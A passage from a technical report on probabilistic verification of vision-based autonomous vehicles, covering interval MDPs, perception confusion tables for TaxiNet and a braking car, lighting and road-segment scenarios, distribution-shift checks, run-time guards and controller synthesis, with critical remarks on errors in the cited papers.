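The product of the estimates is 0.0093, and the intervals give a range of 0.007 to 0.012. The last entry contributes most of this uncertainty, so more pictures with the nose to the right would narrow the range fastest. Alasmari and colleagues automate this decision with the program VERACITY, which selects the next component to test based on how strongly it affects the result and how much the test costs. Without any observations, the interval for an unknown probability runs from 0 to 1.

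FACT gave results for TaxiNet only up to `N` = 4, which allows three moves, because Păsăreanu and colleagues stopped longer calculations after two hours. PRISM, using single probabilities, had handled `N` = 30 in under 0.1 seconds. FACT is slower because the formula grows with every move, and FACT has to find its minimum and maximum over many unknowns. The aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, so the confidence analysis covers only the earliest point at which it could do so.

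To get even that far, the researchers left out every transition that never occurred in the test data. They acknowledge that each should have its own unknown probability and an observation count of zero. With those transitions included, FACT could analyse only the heading limit, and only up to `N` = 3. Leaving them out cut the time for one calculation from 140.7 to 5.8 seconds and made very little difference to the interval. This agrees with the small effect calculated above for the "nose right" error. But the comparison covers only the heading limit over two moves, so it doesn't show that the omission is harmless over longer runs or for a network with fewer visible errors.

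Two other problems affect the published intervals. First, the printed code for the version without a run-time guard seems to swap two counts. For an aircraft in the centre, it lists 604 reports of "left" and 40 of "right", while the confusion matrix has 40 and 604. If FACT ran on this code, the chance of breaking the heading limit in two moves would be about 0.015 instead of 0.010, which would exaggerate the benefit of the guard. Second, for an event with a probability of around one in a million, the intervals did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose. The researchers suspect that the optimisation software can't handle such small numbers, which are the ones that matter most in a safety-critical system.

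### A worst case computed step by step

An *interval MDP* avoids the long formula. It is a Markov decision process in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range. At every step the model checker picks the most harmful probabilities from the ranges, and as *Parametric Verification* (2019) explains for the closely related interval Markov chain, the probabilities out of each state must still add up to 1. Here are some invented ranges for the toy taxiway from the start of the report:

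| From | To centre | To edge | To off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The calculation works backwards from the last step. With one step left, an aircraft at the edge leaves the taxiway with probability 0.15 at worst. With two steps left, the worst choice at the edge is again 0.15 for "off", followed by as much as possible for "edge". That can't be the full 0.3, because "centre" needs at least 0.6, so it is 0.25. The worst case is then 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.1875. From the centre with two steps left it is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. For three steps from the centre, the result is

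$$0.85 \times 0.0225 + 0.15 \times 0.1875 = 0.047.$$

The best case, calculated in the same way, is 0.005. The original single probabilities gave 0.021.

The work per step stays the same however long the run, so an interval MDP can cover horizons that FACT could not. Its results are somewhat more pessimistic, because FACT assumes that each unknown rate has one value throughout the run, while the model checker can use a different value from the range at every step. *Interval POMDP Shielding* also lets the rates vary between steps in its calculations, partly to save computing time and partly so that its guarantee covers error rates that do change during a run.

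### Widening the range for variation inside a class

None of these intervals accounts for the differences between positions in the same class. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues, adds a correction for this. The paper also appeared as *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking*.

The application is a car that should brake for an obstacle. Its perception network either detects the obstacle or misses it. The method has four steps.

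1. Divide the true state, such as the distance to the obstacle, into $m$ classes.
2. Count the detections in each class and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval $[l_i, u_i]$ for its detection rate. Each interval gets an error allowance of $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the allowance for the whole table.
3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data by *logistic regression*, a standard way of estimating how a yes-or-no probability changes with a measured quantity. Let $v_i$ be the amount by which the curve varies within class $i$, and widen the interval to $[l_i - v_i,\; u_i + v_i]$, cutting off anything below 0 or above 1.
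4. Put the widened intervals into an interval MDP with the controller and the car's dynamics, and have a model checker compute the lowest probability of staying safe.

The widening works because the average detection rate for a class always lies between the lowest and highest rates in that class. The rate at any position in the class therefore differs from the average by at most the difference between the lowest and highest rates.

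In a hypothetical class, one of ten, the detector found the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 images. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.87 to 0.92. If the fitted curve falls from 0.95 to 0.83 across the class, then $v_i$ is 0.12 and the final range is 0.75 to 1. Most of that width comes from variation within the class, so collecting more images of the same class would barely narrow the range.

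The theorem says that the resulting model is conservative with a probability that the user chooses. Let $p$ be the real system's probability of staying safe and $p_{\min}$ the lowest probability in the interval MDP. Then

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\,[\,p_{\min} \le p\,] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The outer probability refers to the collection of the data. If many teams each gathered their own data and applied the method with $\alpha = 0.05$, at least 95% of them would get a lower bound that is correct. The proof adds up the allowances of the $m$ intervals, as above. (Its last line prints ≤ where the argument gives ≥, evidently a misprint.)

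The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve's variation within each class is at least as large as the real variation. Cleaveland and colleagues say in a footnote that this assumption largely held in their experiments, and they leave a theoretical treatment for later. The allowance $\alpha$ covers sampling error, but not the error from fitting a curve of the wrong shape.

A logistic curve in distance alone can only rise or fall steadily, so it smooths over a local dip in accuracy. In the previous section's example, a shadow raises the error rate from 2% in one half of a class to 40% in the other. If the curve fitted to all the distances is nearly flat there, it might add one percentage point to each end of an interval around 21%. The true rates in both halves would lie far outside the widened interval, and the model could be too optimistic wherever the car spends its time in the shadow. A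 developer could look for such cases by splitting each class in two and comparing the error rates, although this would only reveal variation on that scale.

### How wide should a class be?

With narrow classes, each interval rests on few images and is wide for that reason. With broad classes, there are plenty of images in each, but the detection rate varies more within the class and the widening is larger. An invented example has 10,000 images spread evenly over 50 m, with a detection rate that falls by two percentage points per metre. For a class with a rate near one half, the approximate uncertainty on either side is:

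| Class width | Images per class | From limited data | From variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 20 | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| 2 m | 400 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 10 m | 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The best class width is near 2 m. More data would allow narrower classes, but the uncertainty from limited data shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, and narrowing the classes uses up part of that gain. At the best width, halving the total uncertainty from limited data and coarse classes takes about eight times as many images.

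The tightest range for each class does not necessarily give the tightest result for the whole system, because wide classes also make the vehicle's movement less certain. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* tested this with a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.036 with square cells 1.0 unit wide, 0.067 with cells of 0.8, 0.695 with cells of 0.75 and 0.9998 with cells of 0.5. The paper's main results, also for cells of 0.5, give guarantees between 0.69 and 0.84 depending on the starting point, and it doesn't explain why the 0.9998 figure is so much higher. In separate simulations under normal conditions, the agent succeeded every time.

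### The braking tests

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method first with a synthetic detector and then with YOLO11, a real object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. They set the synthetic detector's detection probabilities themselves, so they knew the true values the intervals should contain. In CARLA they had to estimate those values.

They gathered the data for the perception model in 500 simulated runs towards an obstacle at a constant 6 m/s, which produced about 181,000 data points. To measure the real safety probability, they ran 500 braking tests, in which the car started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It crashed in 330 of them, so the estimated probability of staying safe is 34%. (With 500 runs, the 95% interval for this figure is about 30% to 38%.)

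The researchers compared three versions of the model over a range of class sizes. The first used single estimated rates, as in the confusion-matrix method for object detectors, and its results never contained the safety probability measured in CARLA. The second used Clopper–Pearson intervals without the widening. Its results contained the measured probability only when the classes were small, as one would expect if variation inside the larger classes was the main problem. The third was the full method, and its results always contained the measured probability.

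However, the full method's ranges were wide, and any wide enough range would contain the answer. The results for different class sizes are also not independent confirmations, because they all used data from the same runs. Checking a claim of 95% confidence would require repeating the whole procedure many times with fresh data and counting how often the ranges miss the answer.

The paper says that the logistic curve didn't match YOLO11's detection rates in CARLA, so the theorem's assumption was doubtful in the more realistic of the two tests. The ranges were evidently wide enough to allow for the mismatch there, but a developer can't infer from this that they would be wide enough for another detector.

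### Many frames from few runs

The way the researchers collected the CARLA data creates two further problems with applying the theorem to it. Neither problem shows that the reported ranges are wrong.

A Clopper–Pearson interval assumes independent samples, but neighbouring frames in a run show the same obstacle from almost the same place. The 181,000 data points come from 500 runs, or about 362 frames per run. If the points were spread evenly over 20 classes, each class would have 9,050 points, about 18 from each run. In the extreme case, the detector would either find the obstacle in all 18 frames or miss it in all 18, so the class would contain only 500 independent results. The real uncertainty would then be 4.3 times what the interval implies, and a 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 35% of the time. The actual effect depends on how alike the frames are and how much the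 runs differ, which can't be worked out from the total number of points.

One solution is to pick one random frame per class from each run. For a detection rate of 70%, this would widen the 95% interval in the example from about ±1 to ±4 percentage points. Even correct intervals would not account for errors that persist during operation. The persistent detector in the previous section misses 10% of frames overall. To allow for its true probability of five misses in a row, an interval MDP would need a range that includes a miss rate of 53%, which is outside any reasonable confidence interval around 10%.

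The other problem is that the data come from a car moving steadily at 6 m/s, while the tests start at 20 m/s and involve hard braking. The theorem requires the detection rate at a given distance to be the same in both. That may be roughly true in a simulator, but braking tips a car forward and changes what the camera sees, and none of the constant-speed runs included braking. The faster car also travels more than three times as far between frames, so errors may persist for a different number of frames. Data from a single speed can't show whether detection depends on speed, and the logistic curve can't add the missing variation. Data from braking runs at several speeds would show this, but the points would have to be divided among more classes.

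There seems to be no published reply to either point. The closest is *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation*, which shares a co-author, Ivan Ruchkin, with the earlier paper and is mainly about checking a model in a new environment. In its experiments, the researchers placed the vehicle in each class separately and recorded 200 position estimates per class for the waypoint agent and 100 for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. This avoids long strings of neighbouring frames and gives every class the same amount of data. However, the waypoint task needed 115,200 estimates to cover its 576 classes, and the method requires being able to place the vehicle anywhere, which is easy in a simulator but expensive on a taxiway.

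That method does not widen its intervals to allow for variation inside a class. As printed, its algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred at least once, but an estimate that never occurred in 100 samples could still have a rate of 3%. Finally, it divides the error allowance among the possible estimates in a class but not among the classes, so with a 5% allowance, up to about 29 of the 576 classes could be expected to have a wrong interval.

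To allow for movement between classes, the algorithm tries the corners of each class, applies the controller and dynamics, and lets the model checker choose among all the classes in between. This is safe only if the most extreme movement starts from a corner, and a neural network controller, like the one in the hill-climbing task, does not guarantee that. In the experiments, the models covered every simulated run, but they were also pessimistic or large, and the researchers describe balancing the two as difficult for the hill-climbing car. The guarantees of 0.9991 they report for the car are for starting points a few steps from the goal, where it is already moving towards the goal at or near full speed.

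## What if conditions differ from the test data?

Intervals can allow for limited data and coarse classes, but they still reflect the conditions in which the test images were taken. Error rates at night may be quite different from those measured by day, and more daytime images won't reveal them.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes *label shift*, in which the true classes become more or less common but the images for each class stay the same. This doesn't affect a perception table, because its rows don't depend on how common each class is. *Covariate shift* is a change in the images themselves, and it can alter every entry in the table. The paper's example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

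### Bright and dark taxiways

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, by Christopher Watson and colleagues, divides Boeing's test images for TaxiNet into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet reported the right heading class for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. Its accuracy on the whole set was 69.99%, which is far from its accuracy in either condition. These figures imply that about 43% of the images were bright, and a different mix would have given the same network a different score.

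The dark images also contain most of the false "nose left" reports that steer the modelled aircraft to the right. Among images where the aircraft was in the centre class and pointing straight, and TaxiNet correctly reported the centre, TaxiNet wrongly reported "nose left" in 54.8% of the dark images (621 of 1,134) and 4.2% of the bright ones.

Watson and colleagues made one table for each lighting condition and built a Markov chain from each table. They call a fixed number of steps in one condition a *scenario*, and their TaxiNet scenarios last 20 moves. The table below gives the worst-case error probability for two scenarios in a row.

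| Lighting | Nominal start | Near the line | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

"Nominal" means that the aircraft starts in the centre class, pointing straight, with probability at least 0.9. The analysis assigns the remaining 0.1 to the worst-case starting states. The other two starts specify only the position, again with probability at least 0.9, and assume the worst-case heading.

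The pooled row uses a single table for all the images, which amounts to picking the lighting at random again for every move. The resulting risk of breaking a limit, 0.307, is ten times the risk in bright light and a little over half the risk in the dark, which is 0.551. It is a fair estimate of the average over many aircraft, since about 33% would break a limit if 43% of them taxied entirely in bright light and 57% entirely in the dark. But an airport deciding whether to allow the system after sunset needs the risk in the dark, which can't be worked out from the pooled table.

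The order of the conditions matters too. From a start near the line, the result is 0.570 when dark comes before bright and 0.371 when bright comes first, probably because 20 moves in good light let the aircraft recover from a poor start before the network becomes unreliable.

Watson and colleagues used joint tables for position and heading, so the roughly 4,800 bright images provide only about 21 on average for each of the 225 entries, yet they treat the resulting rates as exact. They also model the lighting as switching at once from bright to dark, and leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work.

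### Multiplying scenarios

A long journey may pass through many conditions, and building a new model for every sequence would be slow. Watson and colleagues instead compute a *summary* of each scenario once. It consists of a matrix $A$ and a column of numbers $b$. The entry $A(s,s')$ is the probability that a vehicle starting the scenario in state $s$ finishes it in state $s'$ without an error, and $b(s)$ is the probability that it reaches the error state on the way. If $P$ is the transition matrix for the condition and the scenario lasts $H$ steps, then

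$$P^H = \begin{bmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The bottom row means that a vehicle in the error state stays there. For TaxiNet, $A$ is a $15 \times 15$ matrix, with one row and one column for each combination of position and heading.

Two scenarios in a row have the summary

$$(A_1 A_2,\;\; b_1 + A_1 b_2).$$

The vehicle either fails in the first scenario or survives it, arrives in some state, and fails from there in the second. Here is the small example from the paper, with two states besides the error state:

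| Start | Finish in state 1 | Finish in state 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the vehicle starts in state 1 and goes through this scenario twice, its error probability is

$$0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

From state 2 it is 0.21. If the starting state is uncertain, the error probability is the average of these two numbers, weighted by how likely each start is. An optimisation program can therefore find the worst start that meets given conditions, which is how the researchers got the TaxiNet figures above. The same calculation can be reversed to show that the vehicle must start in state 1 with a probability of at most about 0.31 to keep the error probability over two rounds below 0.25.

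Computing the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds. After that, analysing any sequence takes only a few small matrix multiplications. Without summaries, PRISM took 482 seconds to calculate the error probabilities for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

### A bound for any order

Summaries still require the analyst to know the sequence, and nobody can say in advance when clouds will cover the sun. For this case Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers every order at once. It needs a condition on where the vehicle may start, and an error level $e$, such that in every scenario on the list

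- a vehicle that meets the condition fails with probability at most $e$, and
- if it doesn't fail, it meets the condition again at the end.

The vehicle then survives each scenario with probability at least $1-e$, whatever came before, so over $k$ scenarios

$$\Pr[\text{error}] \le 1-(1-e)^k.$$

In the small example, a suitable condition is that the vehicle is in state 1 with probability at most 0.5. The error probability is then at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, and a surviving vehicle is in state 1 with probability at most 0.47, so the condition holds again. (The paper allows up to 0.7 in state 1 and still states a limit of 0.15, but the error probability can then reach 0.17.)

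With $e = 0.15$, the bound for five scenarios is 0.56. If all five are this same scenario, the bound is nearly exact, since the true worst case is 0.55. The bound becomes loose when the scenarios differ, because it treats each one as if it were the worst. If four of the five had an error probability of only 0.01, the total error probability would be about 0.18, but the bound would still be 0.56.

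For TaxiNet, the researchers picked a value for $e$ and took as their condition that the error probability is at most $e$ in every scenario on the list. A solver then checked whether the condition still held after each scenario, and if it didn't, they tried a higher value. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they report $e = 0.306$, which bounds the error probability at 0.52 over two scenarios and 0.84 over five. The bound is the same whether the scenarios are all bright or all dark. If the analyst knows that the light will stay bright, and the aircraft starts in a good enough state, $e = 0.01$ works and the bound for five scenarios is 0.05.

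### A car that turns right better than left

The conditions on the list need not be weather. Watson and colleagues also modelled a small race car, inspired by the F1Tenth competition, on tracks made of straight segments, left turns and right turns. A neural network estimates the car's position on a grid from 21 lidar distances. The car fails if it hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps to finish a segment. The nominal start is again the good one, with probability at least 0.9.

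| Four segments | Worst case for this order | Bound from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left, left, left | 0.338 | 0.995 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.995 |
| Right, right, right, right | 0.069 | 0.43 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 | 0.43 |
| Four straights | 0.00 | 0 |

The car might be acceptable on a clockwise loop but not on an anticlockwise one, and an average over all turns would hide this. The bounds in the last column follow from $e = 0.74$ for tracks with any kind of segment, 0.13 for tracks without left turns and 0 for straights alone. The rule gives almost no information about a general track. It is more useful for seeing what happens when left turns are ruled out.

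A single left turn after a right turn and two straights is more dangerous than four left turns in a row. The starting position hardly changes the 0.514, which suggests that the danger comes from how the car enters the turn after the straights. An error rate for left turns alone would not show this, but the summaries do because they carry the car's position from one segment to the next.

The analysis also assumes that the controller always knows which kind of segment the car is on. A real car would have to detect that as well, and could get it wrong.

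Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, tried a similar decomposition without perception tables or classes. They simulated a car 1,000 times on each of four kinds of road (straight, curve, intersection and roundabout) and used these runs to predict its behaviour on longer routes. A car that has just left a roundabout enters the next road differently from one placed there at random, so they gave more weight to runs whose starting states resembled the car's state at the end of the previous road.

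Pomalapally and colleagues compared 28 predictions with direct simulations of the whole routes. The two differed by 0.039 on average, and 20 of the 28 pairs were within 0.05. The worst prediction was 0.43, where direct simulation gave 0.31. They attributed this error to too little overlap between the states in which the car left one road and the states in which simulations of the next road began. A table-based summary avoids this problem because it has a row for every starting state, but to do so it has to use coarse classes.

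### Checking an old model against new data

A developer may want to use a system in an environment that its verification did not cover. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Jordan Peper and colleagues, proposes a way to estimate whether the model from the old environment still applies. The researchers build an interval MDP from data collected in the old environment and compute the lowest probability of success it allows. They then collect pairs of true and estimated states in the new environment and estimate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals.

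The second step is Bayesian. For each class, the method starts by treating all possible sets of error rates as equally likely, and then updates this belief with the new counts $n_1, \dots, n_K$ of the $K$ possible estimates. The result is a standard probability distribution, the *Dirichlet distribution*, over the unknown rates $p$. The score for the class is

$$\Pr[\,p \text{ lies within the old intervals}\,], \qquad p \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1+n_1, \dots, 1+n_K).$$

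In practice a program draws many random sets of rates from the distribution and counts how many fit.

A hypothetical detector illustrates how the score behaves. In the old environment, the interval for its detection rate in one class was 0.85 to 0.95.

| Detections in the new environment | Score |
|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.41 |
| 70 of 100 | below 0.001 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.04 |

The score falls sharply when the detector gets worse, as it should. But it is also low when the detector has improved, because it measures whether the new system resembles the old model, and a system that differs from the model can be safer. The score is also low when there are few new images, even if the detection rate hasn't changed.

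Peper and colleagues combine the two steps into a nested guarantee: with a certain confidence, the system in the new environment will meet its requirement with at least a certain probability. The model checker calculates this probability, which describes the outcomes of individual runs. The confidence comes from the Bayesian update and describes how likely the unknown error rates are to lie within the intervals. If the rates lie outside them, the guarantee does not apply.

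The developer can choose how wide to make the intervals. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new error rates, but they also let the model checker use more harmful rates, which lowers the guaranteed probability of success.

### The waypoint test

The main experiment uses a simulated agent with no camera or neural network. The agent starts at (0, 0) and has to come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in under 100 steps, without hitting barriers at $x = 12$ and $y = 12$. It is given its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position contains random noise. Peper and colleagues simulated a changed environment by adding a constant offset to the estimates. They collected 1,000 runs in each environment.

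| Offset | Environments | Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 to 3.00 | 10 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 |

The model checker's lower limit on success was 0.58 for the unshifted environments, so the nested guarantee would be that, with 65% to 78% confidence, the agent succeeds in at least 58% of runs.

The two groups separate perfectly, but the test was easy because every offset in the second group is larger than the 2-unit radius around the waypoint, so the agent was aiming at a point outside its target. The researchers counted an environment as shifted only if the 99% confidence interval for its measured success rate lay entirely below the model's range of 0.58 to 1. They could not classify offsets between 0 and 2.45 this way, so they excluded them. A developer would most need a warning in those cases, for example if the success rate had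 dropped from 100% to 70%.

Counting successes would also have separated the two groups, and it would have given more information. If an agent succeeds in all of 1,000 runs, its success rate is at least 99.5%, with 99% confidence, and this calculation requires no model. The Bayesian check is more useful where closed-loop trials are dangerous or expensive, because in principle it needs only images with known true positions and the network doesn't have to steer.

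### One score for hundreds of classes

Each class has its own score, and Peper and colleagues report the median. They considered reporting the lowest score, but found it too sensitive to classes with few data points. However, nearly half the classes, including the few next to the barrier where errors cause collisions, could score zero without changing the median.

The median isn't the confidence in the nested guarantee either, because the guarantee needs the intervals to hold in all the classes together. The method updates each class separately, so the probability that they all hold is the product of the scores. Suppose the runs passed through only 50 of the 576 classes and the median score was 0.78. At least 25 classes would then score 0.78 or less, and the product would be at most

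$$0.78^{25} \approx 0.002.$$

This applies even to the unshifted environments, where the agent never failed. A system can fall slightly outside the intervals in a few classes and still be about as safe as the model predicts, so such a tiny number isn't alarming. But the reported 0.65 to 0.78 is better understood as a warning signal, and can't be read as the probability that the guarantee holds. The developer has to find out what value is normal for each model.

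The experiment with different class sizes supports this. Besides the guaranteed probability of success, which rose steeply as the classes got smaller, the paper gives a score for each size:

| Width of a class | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.406 |

The paper suggests 0.5 as a reasonable threshold for telling shifted environments from unshifted ones. All four of these scores fall below it, although the text mentions no shift in this experiment.

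The last row is also inconsistent with the main results. Both use classes 0.5 units wide, the same requirement and, as far as the paper states, the same confidence level, but the main experiment gives scores of 0.65 to 0.78 and different guaranteed probabilities of success. The noise could be the reason. The paper gives the variance of the training noise as a constant 0.5 in one place and as a range from 0.5 to 4.0 in another, and less noise would make the task easier. The paper also doesn't state the starting point for this experiment. The results for the four sizes can be compared with one another if everything else stayed the same, but not with the main results.

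The other case study, mountain car, does use images. In this standard test problem for learning algorithms, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. A neural network estimates the car's position from a picture with added noise, and a second network chooses the throttle. The car must reach the top within 200 steps. Peper and colleagues validated this model with 50 further runs at the same noise level. They also show pictures with up to five times as much noise. In one example, the position error grows from 0.25 to 0.58 on a track 1.8 units long. But they report no scores for these noisier pictures, so there is no evidence yet that the method detects a shift in images.

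### Conditions that can be listed

Developers have several options for conditions they can name. The simplest is to make a separate table for each combination of conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For example, three kinds of light, three of weather and two of road surface require 18 tables, each with its own test images.

Akinwande and colleagues avoid the list by treating lighting and weather as continuous quantities with upper and lower limits. They train a model to generate the camera image for any position and any conditions within these limits, then try to prove that the vehicle is safe in all of them. Their proof allows conditions to change at every step, so it also covers light that stays the same for a whole run. This avoids the pooled table's mistake without having to specify how long each condition lasts. However, the guarantee applies to the generated images,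 and they trained and tested the generator only on simulated ones.

Another approach is to divide the conditions according to what is already known about them. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues prove this case and use all their simulated tests on the remaining conditions. This gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system under all conditions with the same amount of computation. However, the tests cover only conditions that the simulator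 can produce.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, February 2026) addresses the same problem for vehicles that must predict how pedestrians and other drivers will move. Safety guarantees for such vehicles' planners no longer hold once behaviour differs from the training data. The paper proposes using a learned model to generate data for the new conditions, and widening the safety margins to allow for that model's inaccuracy. The method was tested on several kinds of change, all in simulation.

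All these methods depend on someone listing the right environmental factors. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) acknowledge that identifying every factor is difficult, and they rely on experts to name the main ones. Their system learns from data which true states could have produced each estimate, and the car acts on the most dangerous of them. They tested it in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios, with varied weather, where the uncorrected car had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that in the other 12, the true state may have been outside the range the system had learned to expect.

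### Conditions that nobody foresaw

No test set contains images of a condition that nobody thought of. The vehicle can only detect during operation that something is wrong, and the check it uses was itself tuned on known conditions. *CLOSER* (2026) tested such a check on robots that search for objects. The researchers set a confidence threshold below which the robot should postpone its decision, and then kept it fixed. In the original environment, the robot correctly postponed 81.4% of the decisions for which it had too little evidence. This fell to 63.7% with a different collection of scenes and to 46.8% with deliberately difficult ones. For a network trained to report "uncertain" as a separate answer, the rate fell only from 84.6% to 79.2%, but the researchers had chosen the difficult scenes themselves.

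*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating the Markov chain while the vehicle is operating. (ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions a system was designed for.) In the paper's example, the vehicle is an autonomous ship and the chain's states are traffic situations, such as many large vessels nearby and little time to a collision. As the ship observes how one situation follows another, it updates the probabilities, and PRISM recomputes the risk. If the risk is too high, the ship treats the most dangerous situations as ones in which it must stop.

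This brought the ship back within its requirements in 14 of 20 simulated variants with random changes to the probabilities. Those requirements were extremely lenient, because the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations only had to be below 0.95. The experiment shows that the calculation can be repeated during operation, but not that the ship would be safe. It also changed only the frequencies of situations already on the original list. A kind of vessel that the ship's sensors can't recognise would not appear in the chain.

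An analyst can at least state how much room the unknown takes up. If the model gives an error probability of $p$ for the listed conditions, and at most a fraction $q$ of runs involve anything else, then the overall error probability is at most

$$(1-q)\,p + q,$$

assuming the worst in every unlisted condition. With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.01$ this is 0.011, nearly all of it from $q$. Making the perception table more precise would hardly change the result. To show with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 0.01, a developer would need about 300 independent runs in real operation without a single unlisted condition, and someone would have to recognise such a condition when it occurred.

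## How are the results used in design and assurance?

The modelled TaxiNet aircraft breaks a safety limit in nearly half of all runs of 29 moves, so its design needs to change. The Markov chain lets an engineer try a change and see the new error probability within a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a run-time guard that discards pictures TaxiNet is likely to misread.

### Discarding doubtful pictures

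The guard is a set of rules about the values of individual neurons. To find the rules, the researchers ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 images and marked those where an estimate was wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. The program Prophecy then fitted a decision tree to the neuron values in the three layers before the output, and extracted rules that only the marked images satisfied. One rule sets eight limits on seven neurons, and 755 images met all eight. The researchers kept the rules that covered the most images. TaxiNet computes these neuron values anyway, so checking them takes very little time.

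On the main test set, 9,125 of the 11,108 pictures pass the guard. This raises accuracy from 62.39% to 65.78% for position and from 69.99% to 76% for heading. (One printed count for the centre class, 2,984, should evidently be 2,894, since only that figure gives the stated percentages.)

The guard is not very precise. It rejects 840 pictures for which TaxiNet reported the correct heading class and accepts 2,190 for which the class was wrong. But it catches 135 of the 211 pictures in which the nose pointed right and TaxiNet reported left. In the model, that mistake is the usual reason an aircraft that has already turned the wrong way exceeds the heading limit.

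The guard adds one step to the Markov chain. Before each estimate, the picture passes with probability 0.821. If it fails, the camera takes another, and after ten failures in a row the system aborts. The estimate comes from a new perception table, built only from images that passed. Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted lower error probabilities with the guard than without it. Applying their published tables one move at a time gives these probabilities of breaking either limit:

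| Moves | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.345 | 0.192 |

The guard roughly halves the risk, although accuracy rises by only three to six percentage points. Over two moves, most of the gain comes from one table entry, the probability of reporting "nose left" when the nose points right, which falls from 0.107 to 0.048.

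An aborted run counts as neither leaving the taxiway nor turning too far, so a guard that rejected every picture would bring the error probability down to zero. The probability of aborting therefore matters as well. In the model it is tiny:

$$0.179^{10} \approx 0.00000003,$$

or about 3 in 100 million for each estimate. Pictures with a straight heading fail more often than average, 21% of the time, and for them the figure is about 2 in 10 million.

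Both figures depend on the ten readings being independent, which is doubtful for photographs taken in quick succession. If a rejected scene always failed again, the system would abort with probability 0.179 at every move, and 86% of runs would abort within ten moves. The true figure lies between these extremes, but it can't be located using single test images.

### Choosing a controller that allows for mistakes

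Discarding doubtful estimates is wasteful if many of them are right. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that keeps them and looks for a controller that treats them with more caution. They first described the method in 2022.

The main example is a warehouse robot. At each waypoint, another moving machine is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A small network predicts whether they will collide, using the other machine's relative position, speed, direction and rate of turn rather than a camera image. The robot then either travels on or waits five seconds and checks again. It must reach the next waypoint without a collision with probability at least 0.9, up from 0.75 in the 2022 version.

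Two checks rate each prediction. The confidence check passes if the network gives its answer a probability of at least 0.8, after a calibration step that brings such probabilities closer to the real success rates. The robustness check passes if no change to the input of size 0.05 or less would alter the answer. With $n$ checks there are $2^n$ possible combinations of results. For each combination $v$, the researchers make a separate confusion matrix $C_v$. If $N_k$ is the number of test inputs in true class $k$, the probability of answer $k'$ together with check result $v$ is

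$$p(k,k',v) = \frac{C_v[k,k']}{N_k}.$$

With the confidence check alone, their 49,000 test inputs give this table:

| True situation | "Collision", passed | "Clear", passed | "Collision", failed | "Clear", failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 0.410 | 0.032 | 0.496 | 0.063 |
| Clear | 0.029 | 0.579 | 0.195 | 0.198 |

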